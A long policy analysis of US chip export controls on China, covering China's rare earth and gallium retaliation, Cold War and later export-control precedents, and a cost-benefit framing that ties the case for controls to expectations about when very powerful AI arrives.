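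| October 2025 | ban on exports from the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plant | Dutch intervention in the company, four days earlier |
| October 2025 | much wider rare earth controls | extension of the Entity List to affiliates, ten days earlier |

China's 2023 rule covered eight gallium and six germanium products from 1 August, according to *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. China's December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation against a chip rule. Two experts quoted by Fortune (2024) said the security of mineral supplies was now "intrinsically linked to the escalating tech trade war".

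In April 2025, China began requiring licences for magnet exports, which did more visible damage than its earlier measures. This was a response to tariffs, so most of the damage is not a cost of the chip controls. But the two disputes soon merged when Washington withdrew its licence requirement for chip design software that summer in exchange for magnets.

In its October 2025 package, China also claimed authority over goods made in other countries if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese rare earth technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Shift Signals 'Reverse Constrainment'* describes this as China's version of the US foreign direct product rule.

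### The truce after Shenzhen

In November 2025 the two governments agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October rare earth package and the December 2024 ban. It kept the April 2025 licence requirement but promised to grant licences more readily. It also kept its ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces and their suppliers.

China has since extended both suspensions by only two months. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension of the rare earth package to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

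A week later the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June, when BIS confirmed that Chinese subsidiaries abroad needed licences, the ministry had only urged the United States to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

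The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect. They agreed to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they made no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

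On 24 November China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese government institute who called this a sign of goodwill. But the extension is short, so the ban could soon return. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

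China has not yet used its control of minerals to retaliate against the November rule. The threat that it will could still help restrain American enforcement, as Rhodium Group expects.

### Stopped lines and split prices

Chinese exporters had to wait for licences after April 2025, and their magnet exports fell to about 1,240 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month because it was short of magnets. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan. European parts makers reported in early June that several production lines had shut and that China had approved only about a quarter of their licence applications.

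The shortage eased within months. Magnet exports recovered to more than 6,100 tonnes in August, after China and the United States reached an interim deal.

The controls left plenty of metal inside China and too little outside, so prices diverged. The European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, tripled within a month of the April controls. The European price of yttrium oxide, which manufacturers need for heat-resistant coatings in jet engines, rose from about $6 a kilogram at the start of 2025 to about $270 by November, when it cost about $7 in China.

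Such quotes come from markets with few trades, so they are a better measure of how scarce the metal was than of what most buyers paid. Manufacturers with long-term contracts or stockpiles may have paid much less.

Some minerals still got through China's December 2024 ban, much as some chips get through the American controls. Reuters found that the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the following five months, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a large part of this probably came from China. American buyers paid more and waited longer, but they did not lose their supply entirely.

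### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as the transistors and diodes that switch and protect electrical circuits. Most cost a few cents each. Its headquarters are in the Netherlands, and its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but packages about 70% of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China.

BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, including Wingtech's affiliate Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that the Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace the chief executive to win an exemption. After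 the Dutch intervention, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant.

Carmakers held little stock and could not quickly approve parts from other suppliers. Honda stopped its factory in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and reduced production in the United States and Canada. It expected to make 110,000 fewer cars and lose about 150 billion yen ($1 billion) in operating profit, or roughly $9,000 for each car not built.

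China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Chips remained scarce, partly because Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and Honda halted lines in Japan and China around the new year.

The American rule was not the only cause of the loss, since the Dutch government chose to intervene and Beijing chose to block civilian car parts. But the episode is the best example of a chip control hurting manufacturers that didn't sell to listed companies or make advanced chips.

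### How a cheap input halts expensive output

Rare earths are a tiny part of a manufacturer's costs. Alfaro and colleagues, economists who studied China's earlier rare earth restrictions, calculate that $1,000 of motor vehicle parts requires about 41 cents' worth of them, including those in purchased components. Even if the price rose tenfold, the parts would cost less than $4 more. But a motor designed around a rare earth magnet won't run without it, so a shortage can cost the manufacturer the whole sale.

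The US Geological Survey modelled the difference between paying more and going without in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). It assumed that China stopped exporting gallium to every country for a year, and estimated that the quantity available outside China would fall by 39.5%. The price follows from how weakly buyers respond to it:

new price / old price = (1 − fall in quantity)^(1 / demand elasticity)

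The study estimates a demand elasticity of −0.53, which means that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by only about 0.5%. The formula gives

(1 − 0.395)^(1 / −0.53) = 2.6

so gallium would cost 2.6 times as much. In the model, American GDP falls by $3.1 billion, or 0.013%, but higher prices account for only 6% of that, about $190 million. The rest is the value of products that companies can't make, nearly half of it in the chip industry.

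Stopping germanium exports would cost only $0.4 billion, because other countries have more spare capacity and larger stocks. Stocks alone could replace 58% of China's exports. According to the United Nations University, the US Defense Department had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium. If China withheld both metals, the loss would be $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9 billion).

*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) assumed that China cut off supplies to the United States alone and that other countries could not pass Chinese material on to it.

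| Withheld by China for a year | Modelled loss of US GDP | Industry that loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Samarium | $4.5 billion | guided missiles and spacecraft |
| Lutetium | $2.1 billion | oil refining |
| Terbium | $1.8 billion | lamps |
| Dysprosium | $1.6 billion | audio and video equipment |
| Gallium | $1.4 billion | semiconductors |
| Germanium | $0.8 billion | semiconductors |

The gallium figure is less than half the earlier one, probably largely because American buyers in this scenario can compete for supplies that China still lets other countries buy. Adding the rows would not give the cost of a general ban, because several shortages could hit the same factories.

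More than 80% of the samarium loss falls on makers of missiles, spacecraft and navigation instruments. The truce helps them least, because China still bans sales to American military users.

These estimates cover only US losses and could be too high or too low. The models assume a complete cut-off for a year, but some supplies got around the actual ban, and the magnet shortage lasted months. The models also spread each shortage across an industry's yearly output, so they can miss the cost of a sudden production stop like Honda's.

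### What happened after the cuts of 2010

China had restricted rare earth exports once before. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and in September it halted shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. World prices rose 10-fold for some rare earths and 45-fold for others. The United States, Japan and the European Union won a case at the World Trade Organization in 2014, and China removed the quotas the following year.

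*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) uses this episode to test how manufacturers respond to losing an input. It scores each industry by how much of five rare earths it needed and how hard those were to replace, then compares more and less exposed industries in the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018.

Outside China, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised patents on using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them by 7.4%. General Motors, for example, patented a way to coat magnet powder that used less dysprosium. The same increase in exposure raised export growth by 0.35 percentage points a year, which would add up to about 3% more exports after eight years. The export gains were largest in Japan and weren't statistically significant in the United States. Exposed industries inside China, which kept their access to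 rare earths, showed no significant gain in patents or exports.

The explanation depends on how easily an industry can replace the input. If rare earths become three times as expensive and a firm's technology stays the same,

change in spending on rare earths relative to labour = 3^(1 − elasticity of substitution)

Alfaro and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.77 for transport equipment, so relative spending on rare earths rises by 28%, which gives firms more reason to invent ways to use less of them. In textiles, the elasticity is 1.39, and firms switch away from rare earths so easily that relative spending on them falls by 35%.

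Demand for electric cars and wind turbines also grew after 2010, which could have raised exports from these industries anyway. But that demand should have helped Chinese exporters too, and they saw no such gain.

### Did the cuts weaken China?

The comparison shows that exposed industries outside China did better than less exposed ones, but not that they did better than they would have without the cuts. To address that question, Alfaro and colleagues used a model of the world economy in which a Chinese export tax triples the price of rare earths abroad. If technology stays fixed, China gains a great deal and other countries lose. If firms can innovate, the losses elsewhere almost disappear and China gains modestly.

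The study therefore supports the view that controls become less effective as users adapt, but not the view that imposing them made China poorer. Alfaro and colleagues suggest that American restrictions on AI chips could backfire in the same way. The comparison fits best where Chinese developers learn to work with fewer chips, but improved magnet recipes are weak evidence of how quickly a country could build an EUV machine.

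Users adapted much faster than new suppliers appeared. In 2010, the year of the cuts, Toyota, Honda and other companies announced work on products with fewer rare earths. The Australian company Lynas opened its processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, six years after the Malaysian government approved it. The main American mine, Mountain Pass in California, reopened but closed again when its owner went bankrupt. It resumed production only in 2018, with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder.

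New mines struggled because prices fell again, partly because the shortage had encouraged innovation and partly because China relaxed its limits. To prevent a repeat, the US Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to guarantee the current owner of Mountain Pass a minimum price for its main magnet metals.

China's share of world rare earth mining has fallen from 98% in 2009 to about 60%, but it still does about 90% of the processing. Because of this, although Japan had had the clearest warning, China was able to use the same controls again fifteen years after the first cuts and stop a Suzuki production line there.

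## What did earlier export controls achieve and cost?

Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for 45 years, and by the 1980s Soviet computing was 3 to 10 years behind. American intelligence blamed that lag mostly on the Soviet system. Some restricted technology still reached the bloc, and most of the controls' measured cost came from lost trade between friendly countries. Two later cases, American rules on satellites and Japanese limits on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers, show how customers react when they can find another supplier.

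### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1987 its members were the United States, 14 other NATO countries and Japan. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement", with no treaty and no penalties for members that broke the rules. It had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. In the early years American aid kept members in the arrangement, because a 1951 law cut off aid to countries that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc.

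CoCom kept three secret lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc usually had to ask the other members for an exception, and a single objection could block the sale. For the less sensitive half of the industrial list, each government decided for itself.

The United States went further than its partners. Only 124 of the 214 categories on its control list matched CoCom's, and it alone required foreign buyers to get permission before reselling American goods. American companies could therefore lose sales to foreign competitors. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. American officials refused, then relented because the Soviets could get such presses from France. CoCom still turned the request down, because France had sold its presses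 without seeking CoCom's approval and never admitted it.

### How much of the Soviet lag came from the controls?

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates on which equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
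| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |

The lag would have been several years longer if the comparison had included quality and volume. Companies outside the Communist world shipped 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet factories made 100 to 1,000 times fewer.

The agency blamed central planning, production quotas that lowered quality, and secrecy that kept engineers from learning about each other's work. Officials also feared that computers would weaken the state's control of information. The agency did not list Western export controls as a reason, although the Reagan administration was tightening them at the time.

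The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from buying a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a type that withstands radiation. The Soviet Union took over the plant, in Yerevan, in December 1976. At its rated capacity, the plant would have made 180 million bits of memory in its first 18 months, but it made fewer than 8 million, or less than 5%, because Soviet metal was so poor. The Japanese supplier stopped making this kind of memory the year it handed over the plant.

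Soviet organisations also wasted much of what they obtained. Drawing on Soviet archives, Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that a truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Olympic committee might all try to get the same IBM computer.

Asia Times attributes the failure of the Soviet chip industry to CoCom's export controls and their improving enforcement, and estimates that the industry was at least seven years behind by the mid-1980s. We can't tell from the size of the lag what caused it, but the controls probably made it longer. The CIA expected that Western factories or production know-how would help the Soviets narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. The Yerevan case suggests that a large gap would have remained even with free trade.

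Soviet agents got around many of the restrictions. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* cites KGB documents, the Farewell papers, which show that about 70% of the items the Soviets acquired in the West from 1976 to 1980 were under export control. The share was about the same over the next five years, when the rules were stricter. This doesn't prove that the stricter rules failed, because the total number of items acquired could have fallen while the share stayed the same.

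The shortages mostly hurt civilian users. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, though the lack of supercomputers held back work such as missile defence.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

By early 1980 the Soviet Union had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A quieter propeller needs precisely curved blades, and the machine that cuts them must control movement along many axes at once. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes.

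In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviets four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian electricity company in Leningrad, but they went to a shipyard. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines as well.

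The nine-axis machines weighed about 220 tonnes each, yet false paperwork was enough to get them past export controls. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom goods and Norway had six licensing officials. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the machines, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them. Western intelligence apparently noticed nothing until 1985.

Norwegian police then found that, over ten years, firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. All four countries belonged to CoCom. Diversion through neutral countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland was a separate problem.

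A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700. The fine covered only later sales of parts and software because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. A one-year ban on trade with Communist countries cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official said that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* that American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The Soviet navy had begun deploying a much quieter submarine, the Victor III, in 1978, so the machines can't explain all of the improvement. But they could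 have mattered a great deal, because propeller noise was one of the main sounds the Americans could still use to find a Victor III.

### The $9.3 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of what the Cold War controls cost the United States comes from a 1987 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, prepared for that report, Finan calculated that the controls cost the country $9.3 billion and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985.

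| Component | Cost in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to other Western countries | $5.9 billion |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | $1.4 billion |
| Administration | $0.5 billion |
| Reduced research spending | $0.5 billion |
| Value of refused licences | $0.5 billion |
| Lost profits | $0.5 billion |

To estimate the largest item, Finan began with analytic instruments, the only industry with a statistical estimate. American officials had first loosened and then tightened their reading of the CoCom rules for these instruments, so he could compare exports under the two readings. He estimated that the controls had reduced exports of the instruments by 7 to 12%. Finan then applied a rate of 10% to all goods sold to other CoCom countries under individual licences and adjusted it for other Western buyers. He assumed half the effect for goods under bulk licences and a tenth of the effect for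 goods that needed no application.

For the Soviet bloc, he assumed that American firms could have won a tenth of the $14.4 billion in sales of less sensitive goods that Europe and Japan made there. He calculated the number of jobs by multiplying the $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion.

The total depends heavily on one industry. It also counts some money twice, because research spending and profits come out of the same sales. Without those two items it would be $8.3 billion. Finan thought his total was too low, since it left out long-term effects and the small firms that never tried to export. But the Congressional Research Service (2000) points out that the loss to the economy is usually only a fraction of the lost sales, since workers and factories can make something else. It cites estimates for the 1990s ranging from $500 million to $14 billion a year.

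Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office oversaw the controls, denounced the report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

Lost sales to other Western countries made up nearly two thirds of the cost, and refused licences only about 5%. European companies told the National Academies' panel that they were switching to suppliers outside the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Finan judged that controls on the most sensitive goods caused the smallest competitive losses, because buyers had few alternatives. These goods made up only about 6% of licensed trade, so the United States could have avoided much of the cost by controlling fewer products.

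### Satellites after 1999

In the 1990s, American satellite companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress feared that the companies' advice would improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999, the State Department therefore licensed commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons, even for sale to allies. Other countries continued to treat them as ordinary goods with possible military uses.

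Industry figures for the American share of the satellite market vary, but all show a steep fall. By one widely quoted estimate, the share fell from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50% by 2008. By another, based on manufacturing revenue, it fell from 63% to about 42%. The European company Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of restricted American parts, and China launched some of them.

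How much of this the rules caused is disputed. Satellite companies blamed slow and unpredictable licensing, but the telecoms crash of 2001 cut demand just after the rules changed, and a weak euro made European satellites cheaper. Buyers worldwide also ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change market shares considerably. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, space companies said the rules had cost them roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales over four years, but companies that want looser rules have a reason to give high figures.

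The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more lenient licensing in 2014, though not for China. The dispute can't be settled from the years that followed, because orders for large communications satellites fell and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for itself.

Replacing American parts was harder than it looked. Thales Alenia Space discontinued its supposedly unrestricted satellites in 2013 after American investigators found restricted components in them.

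### Japan's limits on chip chemicals

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. They included hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning, and the light-sensitive film used in EUV lithography. Japan acted alone and cited security concerns.

Korean chip factories kept running. Japan continued to approve shipments of the film, which hardly anyone else could make. Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace, because the chemical is common and the hard part is purifying it. Korean firms expanded production, and chipmakers also bought from China and Taiwan. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Stella Chemifa, one of the main Japanese producers, saw its operating profit fall by almost 90% in the first quarter under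 the new rules. Japan lifted the limits in March 2023, but by then Korean chipmakers had other suppliers.

### Which conditions hold for chips?

| Case | Other suppliers | Allies taking part | Pace of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers for the Soviet bloc | Europe and Japan, increasingly | most, unevenly | fast |
| Propeller milling machines | firms in at least five countries | yes, but firms cheated | slow |
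| Satellites | European firms | none | slow |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Korea, China, Taiwan | none | slow |
| AI chips | Huawei, in much smaller numbers | Taiwan's foundries must comply | very fast |
| EUV machines | nobody | the Netherlands | slow |
| Etching and deposition tools | Japanese and Chinese firms | Japan and the Netherlands, partly | moderate |

The United States has firmer control over the supply of AI chips than it had over computers in the 1980s. The main chip designers are American, and the foreign direct product rule legally binds the foundries, whereas CoCom relied on goodwill. But enforcement abroad is no easier. Chips are now diverted through Malaysia and Singapore, much as computers were through Austria and Switzerland.

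The speed of progress makes a delay in AI chips unusually costly for the country that suffers it. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. A chip that is four years behind therefore has

2^(4 / 1.43) = 7

times less arithmetic speed than the newest one. Memory bandwidth doubles only about every 3.3 years, so the same delay makes a difference of about 2.3 times.

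A government can easily give up such a lead. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the US rule change that opened the way for H200 exports cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. At the same pace of progress, the lead shrinks from 6.5 years to 2.6.

Rapid progress also limits the damage from smuggling, since smuggled chips soon fall behind and buyers need new ones. Chipmaking equipment stays useful for longer, like Toshiba's milling machines, which could keep cutting propellers for years. SMIC reportedly developed its newest process largely with tools bought before the 2022 rules. But complex machines need installation, spare parts and repairs, so governments can still restrict their use after delivery by stopping the supplier's engineers from visiting.

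The Soviet Union's weaknesses made CoCom's task easier, and China has fewer of them. Galeev and Sastry note that Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, while Chinese companies export worldwide and recruit engineers from ASML and TSMC. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. It has some allocation problems too, since companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, but Beijing is trying to coordinate them better.

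EUV machines best meet the conditions for a lasting control, because they have a single supplier and its government has joined the embargo. Etching and deposition tools are more like the hydrogen fluoride case, since a buyer who loses one supplier can turn to others.

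## When is slowing a rival worth the cost?

If very powerful AI arrives within a few years and gives the first country to build it a lasting advantage, delaying China by even a few months could justify expensive export controls. If AI's effects take a decade or more to appear, the same controls could leave China with an independent chip industry before the delay has helped much. Much of the disagreement over policy is about this timing. Some critics also doubt that restricting chips delays AI much.

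### The main positions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the tightest controls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that democracies should share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny both to adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a nearer goal of a 12-to-24-month lead, well above the present lag on most tests. To reach it, the company wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and distillation, and to close gaps in the equipment controls.

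Amodei also wants American companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Rhodium Group summarises the link between the two demands: if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk them only if China slows down too.

Many in Congress support the controls, though not always for that reason. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both said that sales of Nvidia chips had put national security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, calls opposition to such sales one of the few positions that unite the two parties. The administration has wavered more, but President Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November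 that it would be stricter about sales of the next generation of chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the world's AI to run on American technology. In his written statement for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That would still allow companies to sell China older chips, or fewer advanced ones. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, he has also called chip controls futile because China can link many weaker chips together, and warned that they make American companies lose the markets that pay for their research. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, argued in July 2025 that selling Nvidia's weaker chips to China would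 stop Huawei from using a captive home market to grow and then compete abroad.

Others would restrict only the equipment that is hardest to replace, along with sales to military users. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) made part of this case a few weeks before the sector-wide rules. It argued that limits on older chipmaking tools would hurt American firms and do little to stop Chinese innovation, and that the United States should concentrate on advancing its own technology. Historically, export controls have lasted longest where buyers had no other supplier, which supports restricting the equipment that is hardest to replace. The case for restricting military sales is weaker, because military users need few chips and can download open models.

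Other critics think hardware controls miss what matters most, which is progress in software or wide use of AI. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that developers increasingly improve AI through better software, and that the gains go to whoever uses it most widely. It proposes adding limits on who may use frontier models, through which cloud services and for what purposes. But it also proposes thresholds on the computing power available for training, and those still depend on controlling chips.

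Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts most weight on adoption. He has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. A Chinese lab could therefore match the best American model without China benefiting as much from it.

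### The decision as a sum

These positions are easier to compare as a calculation:

net benefit = months of delay × value of each month − lost sales − retaliation − faster localisation

Only the part of China's lag that the controls cause counts as delay. Nobody has measured it, but Chinese executives' complaints suggest it isn't zero. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money.

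The value of delaying a rival by a month depends on what the leading country could do in that time, such as defend its computer networks before an attacker has an equally good AI model. The cost of lost sales should include only the profit they would have earned and the research they would have funded, plus the government's share, which is 25% of the price for the H200. Retaliation has so far been costly for particular manufacturers and small for whole economies, though a full break in trade would cost far more. Localisation, in which China replaces foreign technology with its own, is the hardest effect to estimate because it appears years later, when the controls may delay China less or even help it.

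Suppose that a set of controls costs $60 billion in lost sales and retaliation, delays Chinese AI by six months until 2030 and makes no difference after that. Suppose also that each month of lead is worth $100 billion at the time when very powerful AI arrives, and nothing at other times. If p is the probability that it arrives before 2030, the controls break even when

p × 6 × $100 billion = $60 billion

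so p only has to be 10%. Now suppose that the controls also speed up localisation, so that Chinese AI in the 2030s is three months further ahead than it would have been without them. The condition becomes

p × 6 × $100 billion − (1 − p) × 3 × $100 billion = $60 billion

and the required probability rises to 40%. These amounts are invented. But they show how two people who put the chance of powerful AI before 2030 at 25%, and agree about what a lead is worth, can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about localisation.

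Amodei expects export controls to cause a long delay and places a very high value on each month of it. Huang expects little delay and large costs. Chatham House mainly doubts that the controls will cause much delay, while Ding mainly doubts that a few months of delay are worth so much.

### How soon will very powerful AI arrive?

In January 2026 Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the right policy depended on whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) or level off for a long time. If it accelerated, they wanted the tightest controls the United States could enforce on every part of the chip supply chain.

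A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) used the same test to argue for looser controls. It said that making models larger had stopped producing breakthroughs and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart. If no country was about to gain a decisive advantage, it argued, strict controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It also cited GLM-5, a Chinese model with coding skills similar to those of American models, which it said relied entirely on Chinese chips.

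The best AI models improved slightly faster in the year to July 2026 than their average pace since late 2024, according to Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

AI has also begun to speed up its own development. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in June Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly for this reason. Rhodium Group thinks models can't yet build their successors without any human help, but may be close.

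By the Brookings article's own test, then, the main premise of its case for loosening controls no longer holds. That alone doesn't justify the tightest controls, because rapid progress doesn't guarantee a lasting lead.

Those who expect a lasting lead argue that experiments take computing power, and that once AI models do much of the research themselves, a company's chips will also determine how many "researchers" it has. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in chips produces better methods and, through them, a durable lead.

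Even a short lag might matter more then. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind when the American leader's models triple the speed of its research. By the time the Chinese developer reaches the same point six months later, the leader has done the equivalent of 18 months of work at the old pace. If Chinese research now triples in speed too, the lag is still six months, but the gap in ability is three times as wide. If the Chinese developer has too few chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader, the gap keeps growing. But if each new improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down first and the follower can catch up. Copying the leader's models would also narrow the gap.

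Even a wide lead in AI capability doesn't automatically make a country more powerful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, before the lead outweighs manufacturing, energy or alliances. Anthropic expects armies to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding replies that Anthropic's evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where he thinks observers have exaggerated AI's role in drones.

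He also cites OpenAI's experience with a software product written entirely by AI. For a time, its team of three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, and had to reorganise their work around supervising the models. Whole armies and economies would take much longer to adapt. This is a good reason to doubt that benefits will arrive within weeks, though the example comes from an early experiment, and more capable models may need less supervision. One of Ding's readers objected that, apart from a single sentence, he dismisses the possibility of recursive self-improvement. If AI can do part of the work needed to adopt it, history is a weaker guide to how quickly it will spread.

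Hacking is the clearest exception to slow adoption, because a government that obtains an AI model able to break into computer networks can use it without rebuilding its economy or retraining its army. A lead of a few months could therefore be very valuable in cyber defence but of little value in manufacturing.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Selling American chips to China can slow Chinese chipmakers only if it takes customers away from them. At present it would take few, because Huawei can't meet demand. A Chinese company that bought an extra Nvidia chip would usually add it to the Chinese chips it could get, so the sale would increase China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

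Beijing itself also protects Huawei's market. It admits H200s in small batches, and since December 2025 it has required chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to the Internet Governance Project. Sacks himself said that month that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who denied that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency, though he had an obvious interest in getting more American chips.

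Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers now feel that advocates of chip sales misled them by claiming that exports would hold back Chinese industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026).

The dependence argument would be stronger if Chinese factories had chips they couldn't sell, because cheap, superior imports could then deprive them of the revenue and practice they need to improve. But Beijing would then have even more reason to block imports. The argument therefore holds only if Chinese buyers are free to choose American chips when that choice would most harm Chinese industry.

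Software is a better way to keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes time. Chinese engineers who keep using Nvidia chips have less reason to improve Huawei's alternative. Renting them chips through American cloud companies, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, would keep them using CUDA and give the United States more control than selling the chips, since a cloud company can cut off a customer but Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. This would work only if Chinese firms couldn't get the same chips from smugglers or less strict cloud companies.

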